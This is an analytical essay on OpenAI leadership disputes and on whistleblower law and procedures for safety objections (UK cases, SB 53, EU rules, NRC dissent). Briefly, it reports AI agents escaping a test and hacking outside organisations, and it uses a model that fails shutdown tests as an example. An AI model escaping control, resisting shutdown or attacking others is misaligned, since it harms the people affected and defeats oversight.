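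OpenAI's leaders have had several such disputes since 2020. Some are unusually well documented because former leaders testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder who later left, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They testified first in depositions and then at a trial in 2026.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Interviewed by the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024, Amodei denied that they had left because OpenAI had made a deal with Microsoft or was selling products. He said the disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI in a cautious and honest way that people could trust. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust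 and pursue your own.

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, remembered a contest over control. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, quotes a 2023 memo in which he complained that Altman had not taken a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman, now its president, fired. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected Amodei's conditions outright, though he admitted that he did not know exactly what they were. He was hardly a neutral witness, since the memo's heading for this episode was "Dario versus Greg, Ilya" and he too would presumably have lost authority if Amodei had taken over all research.

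Both accounts could be true. An ambitious person might ask to run research, and so might someone who thought the research would otherwise be careless. Founding Anthropic also fits both motives, because it gave the Amodeis control and the freedom to do things their way. It would be more useful to know whether they had asked OpenAI for particular safety measures, and whether they would have stayed if Altman had adopted those measures and kept Brockman.

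### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and removed Brockman as a director. In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work, but did not mention safety. The four directors behind the decision were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Most of the staff backed Altman, and within days the board agreed to bring him back.

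Sutskever had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo for the other three. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Most of this reads like a complaint about a bad manager. But according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, Sutskever also said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", so his complaint was about risk as well as management.

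One part of the memo was directly about a safety procedure. OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed new models before release, and the memo accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of the board. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo and was checkable, because company records should show whether the model went through the review, and Kwon could have said what he had told Altman.

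Sutskever had the story and the screenshots from Murati, and he believed her and did not ask Kwon. Two years later he testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and that he had realised he never really knew whether Altman supported or opposed it. He now saw secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". His memo had suggested people for the directors to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them.

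Murati later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony is firsthand support for the memo's general claim, but it doesn't show what happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Both she and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever's interests were mixed, because he still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

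There is also evidence for a power struggle. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever spent about a year collecting material against Altman. He confirmed in his deposition that he had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He kept his memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear, and he sent it to other directors as a disappearing email. These actions look like a plot, but a director who honestly believed that the chief executive was lying to the board would also have had to count votes before acting.

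Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about it, but he recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger would have given Dario Amodei far more power over OpenAI than he had wanted in 2020. But directors could have supported it because they thought Anthropic was the safer company.

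### Helen Toner's paper

The month before the firing, Toner had co-written an academic paper on how AI companies show that they are being careful. It compared Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude, favourably with OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT. Although a director who publicly praises a competitor creates an obvious problem of loyalty, Toner sat on the board of a nonprofit whose mission was to make AI benefit humanity, and her role included overseeing how the company released its products.

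Sutskever found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. A few weeks later he joined her in firing Altman, which makes it hard to describe the four directors as a settled faction. When a lawyer asked him about the paper in 2025, he remembered that it had praised Anthropic but did not remember what it had criticised OpenAI for.

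The attempt to remove Toner then became part of the case against Altman. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley also said that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. If so, Toner's paper criticised a release that the board had no chance to discuss beforehand. The directors could have investigated whether the launch was careless, but by November they were mostly concerned with what people had said about each other.

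### What the outside review found

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because of "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners. OODAloop (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, the new chair, called it "simply a breakdown in trust".

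Other evidence supports the finding about product safety. The board had not given safety as its reason, and Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive during the crisis, said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. So the review did not recast an explicit objection to a product as a personal matter.

The wording also changed from a claim about Altman to a description of a relationship. The old board had said that Altman was not candid, which evidence could show to be true or false. A breakdown in a relationship involves both sides, and people can accept that it happened without deciding whether anyone lied. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, so we know what the directors believed about Altman, but not whether they were right.

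The Decoder reported that the firm had exonerated Altman and found the dismissal unjustified, which overstates the summary OpenAI published. The summary said the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever agreed that the board had rushed, and attributed this to its inexperience.

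Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats, did not accept that the dispute was only a breakdown in a relationship. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

### Can distrust be a safety objection?

Toner later testified that no single event had caused the firing. Fortune (2026) reported that she described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley told the court about growing doubts that the nonprofit board was really overseeing the company, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to become "a lot higher".

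A board depends on other people to tell it about danger. Suppose one release in ten has a serious safety problem, and the directors hear about a problem only if the chief executive reports it. If the chief executive reports nine out of ten problems, a release that reaches the board without a warning has about a 1% chance of having a serious problem. If the chief executive reports only half, the chance is about 5%, even though the products are no more dangerous. A board that assumes nine out of ten problems are reported, when only half are, therefore approves releases that are about five times as risky as it thinks.

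A director who says "I can't rely on what he tells us about releases" is making a safety objection. Someone can test that objection by comparing what the chief executive told the board with what happened. The complaint about the ChatGPT launch fits this description well, and so would the one about GPT-4 Turbo if the memo was right. A lie about which director wanted Toner to leave is less directly about safety, though it could affect who oversees the company. Playing executives off against one another is even less directly about safety, unless it stopped someone from reporting a hazard.

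WilmerHale's finding and the directors' testimony can both be right if the firm counted only worries about particular products as safety concerns. The published summary doesn't explain what the firm counted.

Treating distrust as a safety objection is open to abuse because anyone can claim it. An executive who wants the boss's job, or can't stand the boss, can say that the boss's dishonesty endangers the world. The claim deserves attention when it comes with specific examples that the accused person has had a chance to answer. The board had examples, but it fired Altman before he could answer them.

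Some employees also described their distrust as a reason to worry about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". According to The Decoder, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have misjudged OpenAI's leaders.

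### The fight over computing power

The dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team was about computing power, which determined how much safety research the team could do. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control an AI much more intelligent than people, a problem it said it could not yet solve. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

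Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Murati had also supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, so the leaders who distrusted Altman did not all agree about what safety research needed.

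The promise was vague enough for both sides to feel wronged. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of it coming in the fourth year. So in the first year, the team could have expected 20% while executives thought that 1% was on schedule. The team never received close to 20%, which is inconsistent only with a promise of 20% every year. But OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, before it could receive the rest.

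Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line that Goldman and Kahn (2024) drew on for their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

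Personal politics may have made the shortage worse. Five sources told Kahn that the problems grew after Sutskever helped fire Altman. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win its share of computing power. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short from the start. If so, the falling-out could have deepened the shortage but not caused it. All the sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

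Refusing Leike's requests for chips was a decision about how much effort to put into a danger that OpenAI itself had called unsolved. A manager could also reasonably have seen the requests as one more department competing for chips, which every research group at an AI company wants. Even if a mediator had helped Leike and McGrew get on better, the team would still have been short of chips.

The team may still not have deserved everything it asked for. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They favoured rigorous testing of the models the company was building over theoretical work on how to control much more powerful ones later. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which prevents more harm. Leike and the executives needed to discuss this before dividing up the chips, or at least to agree on what the 20% meant.

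### The reorganisation of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research leader who became vice president of research and safety. In a memo quoted by Zeff in Wired, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work needed more coordination because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

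In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI denied disbanding it. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, when the news site The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its own article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

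The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. Both sides say senior staff now lead the work on separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. OpenAI had already told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared its preparedness work (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

Both structures have sensible arguments in their favor. The Next Web points out that a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and that specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner. But those specialists belong to the teams trying to ship the product. A single team with a known head also makes it easier for regulators and staff to see who was responsible for a decision.

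Most former heads of Preparedness moved to other work at OpenAI, although the turnover could look like a purge. Scandinaro had led the team for about five months and stayed at the company to study AI that improves itself. Aleksander Mądry had moved to research on reasoning in 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, explaining that he had grown disconnected from writing code. Each move may have suited the person, but frequent changes of leader can still weaken a team. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

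Other leaders left the company that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quotes an unnamed source who said people saw the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of "underperforming leadership". Those who left included chief revenue officer Denise Dresser and former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap. Heidecke, ethics head Chloé Bakalar, chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left.

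Axios does not say which of these people the source meant. The description does not fit Fidji Simo well. She was Altman's deputy, and she stepped down for health reasons and remained an adviser. Brockman publicly gave a different explanation, that the company's focus was changing, and praised Dresser's work. Earlier in the year, before Achiam left, OpenAI had dissolved the seven-person mission alignment team he led and made him chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

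None of these reports describes a safety objection by any of the executives who left. The remark about underperformance is therefore not evidence that a safety disagreement was recast as a management problem, even if it was meant to include the safety leaders. Some of them may have objected in private, but working in safety and then leaving does not show that they objected.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two other employees warned top executives by email that security was inadequate, months before the company's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked outside organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. They put the schedule ahead of the warning, but they did not recast it as a complaint about the employees. Any connection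 between either employee and the executives who left would be a guess.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. Readers can assess that argument without knowing what his managers thought of his work.

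## How to tell whether the conflict was about safety, conduct or both

Readers can judge David Robinson's argument for nuclear-style safeguards without knowing how he got on with his managers. But deciding whether a dismissal was fair usually requires looking at both the objection and the conduct of the person who made it. Judging one doesn't settle the other, because an engineer can be right or wrong about a failed test however they treat their colleagues.

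People also use safety claims in personal disputes. Suppose two technicians want the same promotion, and the one who loses it reports that the winner's valve tests are unsound. A manager who suspects a grudge may be right, but a rival may also have examined the tests more closely than anyone else, so someone still has to check them. If the tests are sound, the report was mistaken, but it was malicious only if the technician who made it knew that. Records may suggest bad faith if they show that this technician approved the same tests a month before the promotion, or rejected every proposal for a new test that could settle the matter.

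### The case for acting on manner or confidentiality

Employers have a strong argument that raising a concern should not excuse everything an employee does while raising it. English judges have given the examples of someone who makes a genuine complaint in racist language, threatens violence, or insists on ringing the managing director at home at 3 a.m. Mistreated colleagues have rights too. Tolerating abuse can also make a workplace less safe. A senior engineer who is right about the shutdown failures may also humiliate a junior tester for questioning a result, and the tester may then keep quiet about the next doubt.

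The argument about confidentiality is just as serious. Judges have described an employee who hacks into the employer's computers to prove that their security is weak. At an AI company, an employee who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to show that a thief could do it would have caused part of the harm they were warning about. A company also can't let each employee decide alone which technical details are safe to share outside the company, because a well-meaning employee may not know what an attacker could do with them.

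Both arguments can justify a penalty that fits the conduct, but neither justifies leaving the objection unanswered. A company can discipline an engineer for swearing and still rerun the shutdown test in the same week.

### Separating the message from its manner

British employment law makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the only or main reason for it was a protected disclosure. Employers sometimes say they were reacting instead to the way the employee made the disclosure, or to something the employee did around it. Judges then have to decide whether that conduct was "genuinely separable" from the disclosure. If it was, and it was the real reason for the dismissal, the automatic protection doesn't apply.

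The distinction between protected activity and misconduct comes from cases about trade union members. In 1976 a judge wrote that the protection for union activities must not excuse misconduct, but that employers must not be too quick to find misconduct in those activities. In Martin v Devonshires Solicitors, a later case about discrimination complaints, the tribunal warned that employees often complain in unreasonable ways, and that an employer who objects to ordinary bad temper or inaccuracy in a complaint is normally objecting to the complaint itself.

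Objectors can lose even when they behave well, as three nurses at a walk-in centre in Wythenshawe, Manchester, found in 2011. They had correctly reported that a colleague was overstating his qualifications. He kept his job, the nurses continued to press the matter, and both sides filed grievances. Managers eventually moved two of the nurses and removed the third because they saw no other way to end the conflict. The Court of Appeal accepted that the managers acted because of the dysfunctional workplace, not the disclosures, but added that an employer's harmful treatment of a blameless whistleblower "cries out for an explanation".

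### Kong v Gulf International Bank

The leading decision on separability is the Court of Appeal's *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022). Ling Kong was head of financial audit at the bank's British company. Her appraisals were "outstanding" or "exceeded expectations" every year, though several colleagues sincerely thought she was inflexible and lacking in interpersonal skills.

In 2018 Kong audited a fund that used a standard legal template for lending between banks in deals with companies that were not banks. She thought the template gave the bank too little protection. Jenny Harding, the head of legal, disagreed and deleted many of the points in Kong's draft report. On 22 October Kong emailed to ask why. Harding came to Kong's office, already agitated, and Kong questioned Harding's legal awareness of the template problem. Harding walked out and slammed the door.

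The next day Kong wrote that she had no concern about Harding's integrity, but that the legal team's question about the template was "a reflection of legal awareness". An employment tribunal later found the email conciliatory. Kong's manager, who received a blind copy, called it totally unacceptable and told her to apologise. Harding told several colleagues that Kong had attacked her professional integrity, and she turned down mediation. The bank dismissed Kong for her behaviour on 3 December, a week after issuing her final audit report, which included her concerns about the template and gave the British business its first rating of "Generally Unsatisfactory".

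The tribunal found the dismissal "wholly unfair". It also found that Harding had complained about Kong partly because Harding objected to the content of Kong's disclosures. Kong's claim about that treatment would have succeeded if she had brought it in time. The tribunal decided that the three people responsible for the dismissal had acted because Kong questioned a colleague's competence, not because of what she had reported about the template.

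The Court of Appeal upheld this. Lady Justice Simler wrote that Kong could have reported the problem without explicitly criticising Harding. The legal question was what had actually motivated the decision-makers, so it didn't matter that the tribunal thought Kong had behaved broadly reasonably. The court also refused to require a minimum level of bad behaviour before an employer could rely on conduct.

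Kong still won an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal. According to Mondaq's *Dismissal for questioning a colleague's competence in connection with a protected disclosure*, the law at the time capped compensation for ordinary claims and required two years' service. Claims for automatically unfair dismissal had no cap, and employees could bring them from their first day.

### Royal Mail v Jhuti

British courts sometimes look beyond the people who made the decision. Ms Jhuti, a media specialist at Royal Mail, told her manager that a colleague might be breaking guidance from Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to New Law Journal's *Whistleblowing was 'real reason'*, the manager questioned her understanding of the guidance in the four-hour meeting that followed. She left thinking her job was at risk and withdrew the allegation.

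The manager then bullied Jhuti and built up a false record of poor performance in emails and elsewhere. Royal Mail appointed someone else to decide whether to dismiss her. Jhuti was off work with stress, anxiety and depression and could not give her side, so the decision-maker believed the record and dismissed her for poor performance.

The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019) explains why Jhuti won. If someone above an employee wants her dismissed for one reason but hides it behind an invented one, and the decision-maker adopts the invented reason in good faith, the hidden reason is legally the reason for the dismissal. The court expected such cases to be uncommon.

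Kong's lawyers had also tried to use this rule. Harding was wrong to say that Kong had attacked her integrity, but she was genuinely upset, and the tribunal thought a more accurate word would not have changed the outcome. British courts can therefore correct for a manager who lies about an objector much more easily than for one who sincerely takes an objection as a personal attack. Research on how people misread one another at work suggests that this second kind of manager may be common.

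### The American contributing-factor test

Under several American whistleblower laws, the employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it was not the main one. The employer then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee even if the employee had made no report.

Suppose someone could measure a company's motives and found that an engineer's insults accounted for 70% of a decision to dismiss, and the engineer's safety report for 30%. British law looks at the main reason for a dismissal, which here is the insults, so the dismissal is not automatically unfair. Under the American test, the company must prove that the insults alone would have led to the dismissal, because the report contributed to the decision. Britain uses a test closer to the American one for lesser penalties. A demotion is unlawful if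 a protected disclosure had more than a trivial influence on it, so an engineer demoted for the same mix of reasons would win.

The US Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) settled whether the test requires an employee to prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for customers of the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor told him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS dismissed him. A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

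The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employer that treats someone worse because of a report has broken the law whether or not anyone bore a grudge. This matters when a safety disagreement is recast as a personal or management conflict, because a manager can honestly regard an objector as a difficult colleague and feel no hostility to the report.

In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The court held that his report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again that November, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*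 (2025).

American discrimination law often gives employees less leeway in how they complain. *Suppressed Anger, Retaliation Doctrine, and Workplace Culture* (Eisenstadt and Geddes, 2018) argues that judges in discrimination cases rarely question an employer's claim that an employee was insubordinate while complaining. The paper mentions a former Google engineer who alleged that a director had sexually harassed her. She had poured a drink over the director's head, and by her account the personnel department focused on his humiliation. An employer could reasonably address her conduct, but it had no bearing on whether the harassment had happened.

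### Does separability reward recasting?

The whistleblowing charity Protect, which took part in Kong's appeal, thinks the result was dangerous. It warned in *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022) that an employer could now dismiss someone for the upset and broken relationships that often follow a disclosure. If Protect is right, recasting an objection as a conflict between colleagues gives a company a legal defence.

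None of the three people who dismissed Kong had looked at the concerns behind her quarrel with Harding, and the tribunal mentioned this when explaining why her disclosures had not motivated them to dismiss her. A company could therefore be safer in court if the people who dismiss an employee have not looked at the concerns she raised.

Protect had proposed a stricter test. Under it, a tribunal would normally treat conduct that was part of making the disclosure, or followed from it, as separate only if the conduct was serious misconduct or wholly unreasonable. Protect's barrister said Kong would have won under this test.

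The judges replied that they had not created a general gap in protection. They said that the way someone makes a disclosure is normally part of the disclosure, and that employers will rarely be able to rely on the upset or implied criticism it causes. They also thought a fixed threshold would misdescribe the facts, because an employer that really did dismiss someone for rudeness would have to be treated as if it had dismissed them for whistleblowing.

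The reply is convincing in cases of racist abuse and threats, but less so in the case of Kong, who had tried to spare Harding embarrassment by raising the point privately. Her criticism was also closely tied to what she was reporting. Someone who says a safety test is badly designed can hardly avoid criticising whoever designed it. Under Protect's threshold, an employer would sometimes be blamed for a motive it didn't have. That may be acceptable where the danger is to the public, because an employer can avoid the blame by choosing a warning over dismissal when the misconduct is minor.

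### What protects AI employees now

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has the most specific protection for AI workers in the United States. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strongest protection is for covered employees, whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

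Under the text published by FindLaw, these employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The definitions, also on FindLaw, set a high bar. The model must be capable of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
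- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

An engineer whose model fails 3% of its shutdown tests might struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that the failures could lead to a catastrophe, but there may be an easier way to qualify for protection. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that California already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency, and that SB 53 added new legal requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If the plan promises a failure rate below 1%, the engineer can report the breach without predicting how many people would die.

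These larger developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic risk. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with directors at least quarterly, except with any director or officer accused in the report. In court, SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test, and the company must prove that it had "legitimate, independent reasons" for what it did. Judges may have to decide whether the tone of a report can ever be independent of the report, much the same problem as in Kong.

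Critics think too few people can use these protections. Late changes to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors to test their models for safety. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue of $500 million, though an employee can also sue. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) expects companies to dispute every qualification in the definitions, which would make cases slow and expensive.

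The list of people who may receive a report of catastrophic risk is also short: the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with power to investigate. It excludes the press and outside evaluators such as METR, so it would offer little help to someone dismissed over messages to an evaluator.

The European Union's rules are broader. The whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Enforcement of the Act began that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch explain that contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff can all qualify. The rules set no minimum number of deaths. Trade secrets have some protection, but a whistleblower may reveal one if doing so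 is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

The report must still concern a breach of EU law. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether this covers risks from a model used only inside a company, and some countries may be slow to update their own laws. The European Commission's AI Office runs a reporting channel and promises to acknowledge reports within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that workers in the United States can use the channel, but the office can't protect them from retaliation.

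The United States has no equivalent federal protection specifically for AI workers. Senator Charles Grassley proposed one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but it was still a bill when Luskin wrote that October. It would cover both employees and contractors, who would need only to believe in good faith that they were reporting a violation or a security vulnerability. Existing federal law protects some AI workers indirectly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the statute in Murray's case, protects people at publicly traded companies who report fraud, so it might cover someone who says a company misled its shareholders about safety.

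### How much a stated reason tells an observer

An employer's accusation of misconduct may be almost no help in showing why a dismissal happened, though outsiders often treat it as the main evidence. A fact helps to distinguish retaliation from a genuine conduct case only if it is more common in one than in the other, and employers may accuse the employee of misconduct about as often in both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 people who raised safety objections lose their jobs, 100 in retaliation and 300 for genuine misconduct. Employers cite conduct in 95% of both groups, because an employer that is retaliating is unlikely to admit it. Nobody answers the technical claim in 60% of the retaliation cases, but this happens in only 20% of the misconduct cases, because most employers with nothing to hide look into the claim anyway.

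| What the observer learns | Retaliation | Genuine misconduct | Share that are retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| The employer cites conduct | 95 | 285 | 25% |
| Nobody answered the technical claim | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Somebody answered it | 40 | 240 | 14% |

An accusation of misconduct doesn't change the odds that the dismissal was retaliation. Employers leave the safety claim unanswered three times as often in retaliation cases as in cases of real misconduct, so an unanswered claim raises those odds from 1:3 to 1:1. It doesn't prove retaliation, since half of the employers who ignored the claim had dismissed someone for real misconduct.

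Nobody has measured the real percentages, and the result depends heavily on them. If half the employers in genuine cases carelessly ignored the technical claim, there would be 150 such employers alongside the 60 retaliators, and the retaliators' share would rise only from 25% to about 29%. The table also puts every case in one of two groups, although many dismissals have more than one cause.

### What to check

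By the same reasoning, an investigator should also check when somebody first complained about the employee's conduct. A complaint that predates the objection is unlikely to be a response to it. Murray received a strong review shortly before the recommendation to remove him, which is suspicious. In Kong's case the disclosure and the offending remark came in the same conversation, so the dates can't separate them. If managers ignore an objection for months, even a calm person can become angry, and the resulting misconduct is real even though the employer helped provoke it.

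How the employer treats similar behaviour by people who raised no objection is probably more informative. Kong and another colleague had already had heated exchanges in which he shouted at her and accused her of deceit, and neither lost their job. The comparison has to be close, though, because sending an outsider a draft about office culture is less serious than sending one about a security flaw.

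A stated reason that keeps changing is a warning sign. Kong's dismissal letter said that "stakeholders" no longer wished to work with her, but the tribunal found that this was true only of Harding. But a consistent reason can also be false. Jhuti's manager built up a false record of poor performance against her, which convinced an honest decision-maker.

For the same reason, even when someone independent made the decision, an investigator needs to know who put the file together, whether that person was a target of the objection, and whether the employee had a chance to answer. Jhuti never managed to put her case to the person who dismissed her. At Gulf International Bank, the head of personnel wrote the briefing that preceded the decision, and the tribunal found that she had written it to bring about Kong's dismissal.

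An investigator shouldn't simply multiply the effects of these clues together, because they may share a cause other than retaliation. A badly run company may ignore technical reports, punish people inconsistently and write careless dismissal letters without retaliating against anyone. Suppose that comparable conduct usually went unpunished, and that this was twice as common in retaliation cases as in others. Combined with the unanswered claim, this clue would multiply the odds of retaliation by six, raising the share in the invented example from 25% to about 67%, but only if the two clues were independent.

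The easiest of these to check is usually whether anyone answered the technical claim, because a real answer leaves a test result, a calculation or a reasoned reply. An answer can also be partial. Gulf International Bank published Kong's concerns in the final audit report, which counts in its favour, but the follow-up to that audit had still not taken place when the tribunal heard her case in January 2020, more than a year after her dismissal.

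## Procedures that keep a safety objection on technical ground

An employer can arrange in advance for someone to answer a technical claim, whatever happens to the person who made it. These procedures usually require the objector to write the claim down, someone outside the objector's chain of command to answer it on its merits, and anyone with a complaint about the objector's conduct to raise it separately.

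In the shutdown example, the engineer would submit the test log with a page stating the result and the agreed limit. A specialist from another department would have to reply in writing, either explaining why the result doesn't matter or asking for more test runs. The project lead could still complain about being surprised in the meeting, but the personnel department would handle that complaint in a separate file.

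### How a differing professional opinion works

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a detailed procedure of this kind for its own staff, who can file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted. Staff who disagree with a draft use a related procedure called non-concurrence. The agency set out the steps for differing professional opinions in a directive (NRC, 2023) and shortened the deadlines in March 2026.

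Almost any employee or contractor can file an objection. The main exceptions are the commissioners, certain confidential appointees, and lawyers who want to challenge a position they are defending in a case. On the form, objectors describe the agency's position, how their own view differs, what could go wrong if the agency keeps its position, and what it could do instead. They should normally talk to managers before filing. They should also avoid naming people or making derogatory remarks, and send any allegation of misconduct to the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. These rules remove most of the personal material before anyone reviews the claim. Someone who wants to stay anonymous to the reviewers can ask a manager to file for them.

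A programme manager then screens the form with the director of the Office of Enforcement. They reject personal grievances, complaints of reprisal, and issues the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information. The programme manager may also try "rapid resolution", usually a meeting between the objector and the official who will decide the case. If the two agree on what to do and the objector withdraws, the case closes.

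Rapid resolution saves time but carries some of the same danger as mediation. The directive allows the official to pursue the issue after a withdrawal but doesn't require it. The NRC also leaves withdrawn cases off the internal website where it posts the others.

If the case continues, the NRC normally appoints a panel of three, including someone from a list the objector supplied. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can never be the objector's boss or boss's boss. No member should have authority over the objector and, as far as possible, none should have helped form the disputed position.

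The panel first writes a short summary of the issues and asks the objector to agree to it. If the personnel officer who summarised the engineer's email had needed the engineer's agreement, the engineer could have put the failure rate back in. The panel must also disregard the objector's qualifications and "possible motives".

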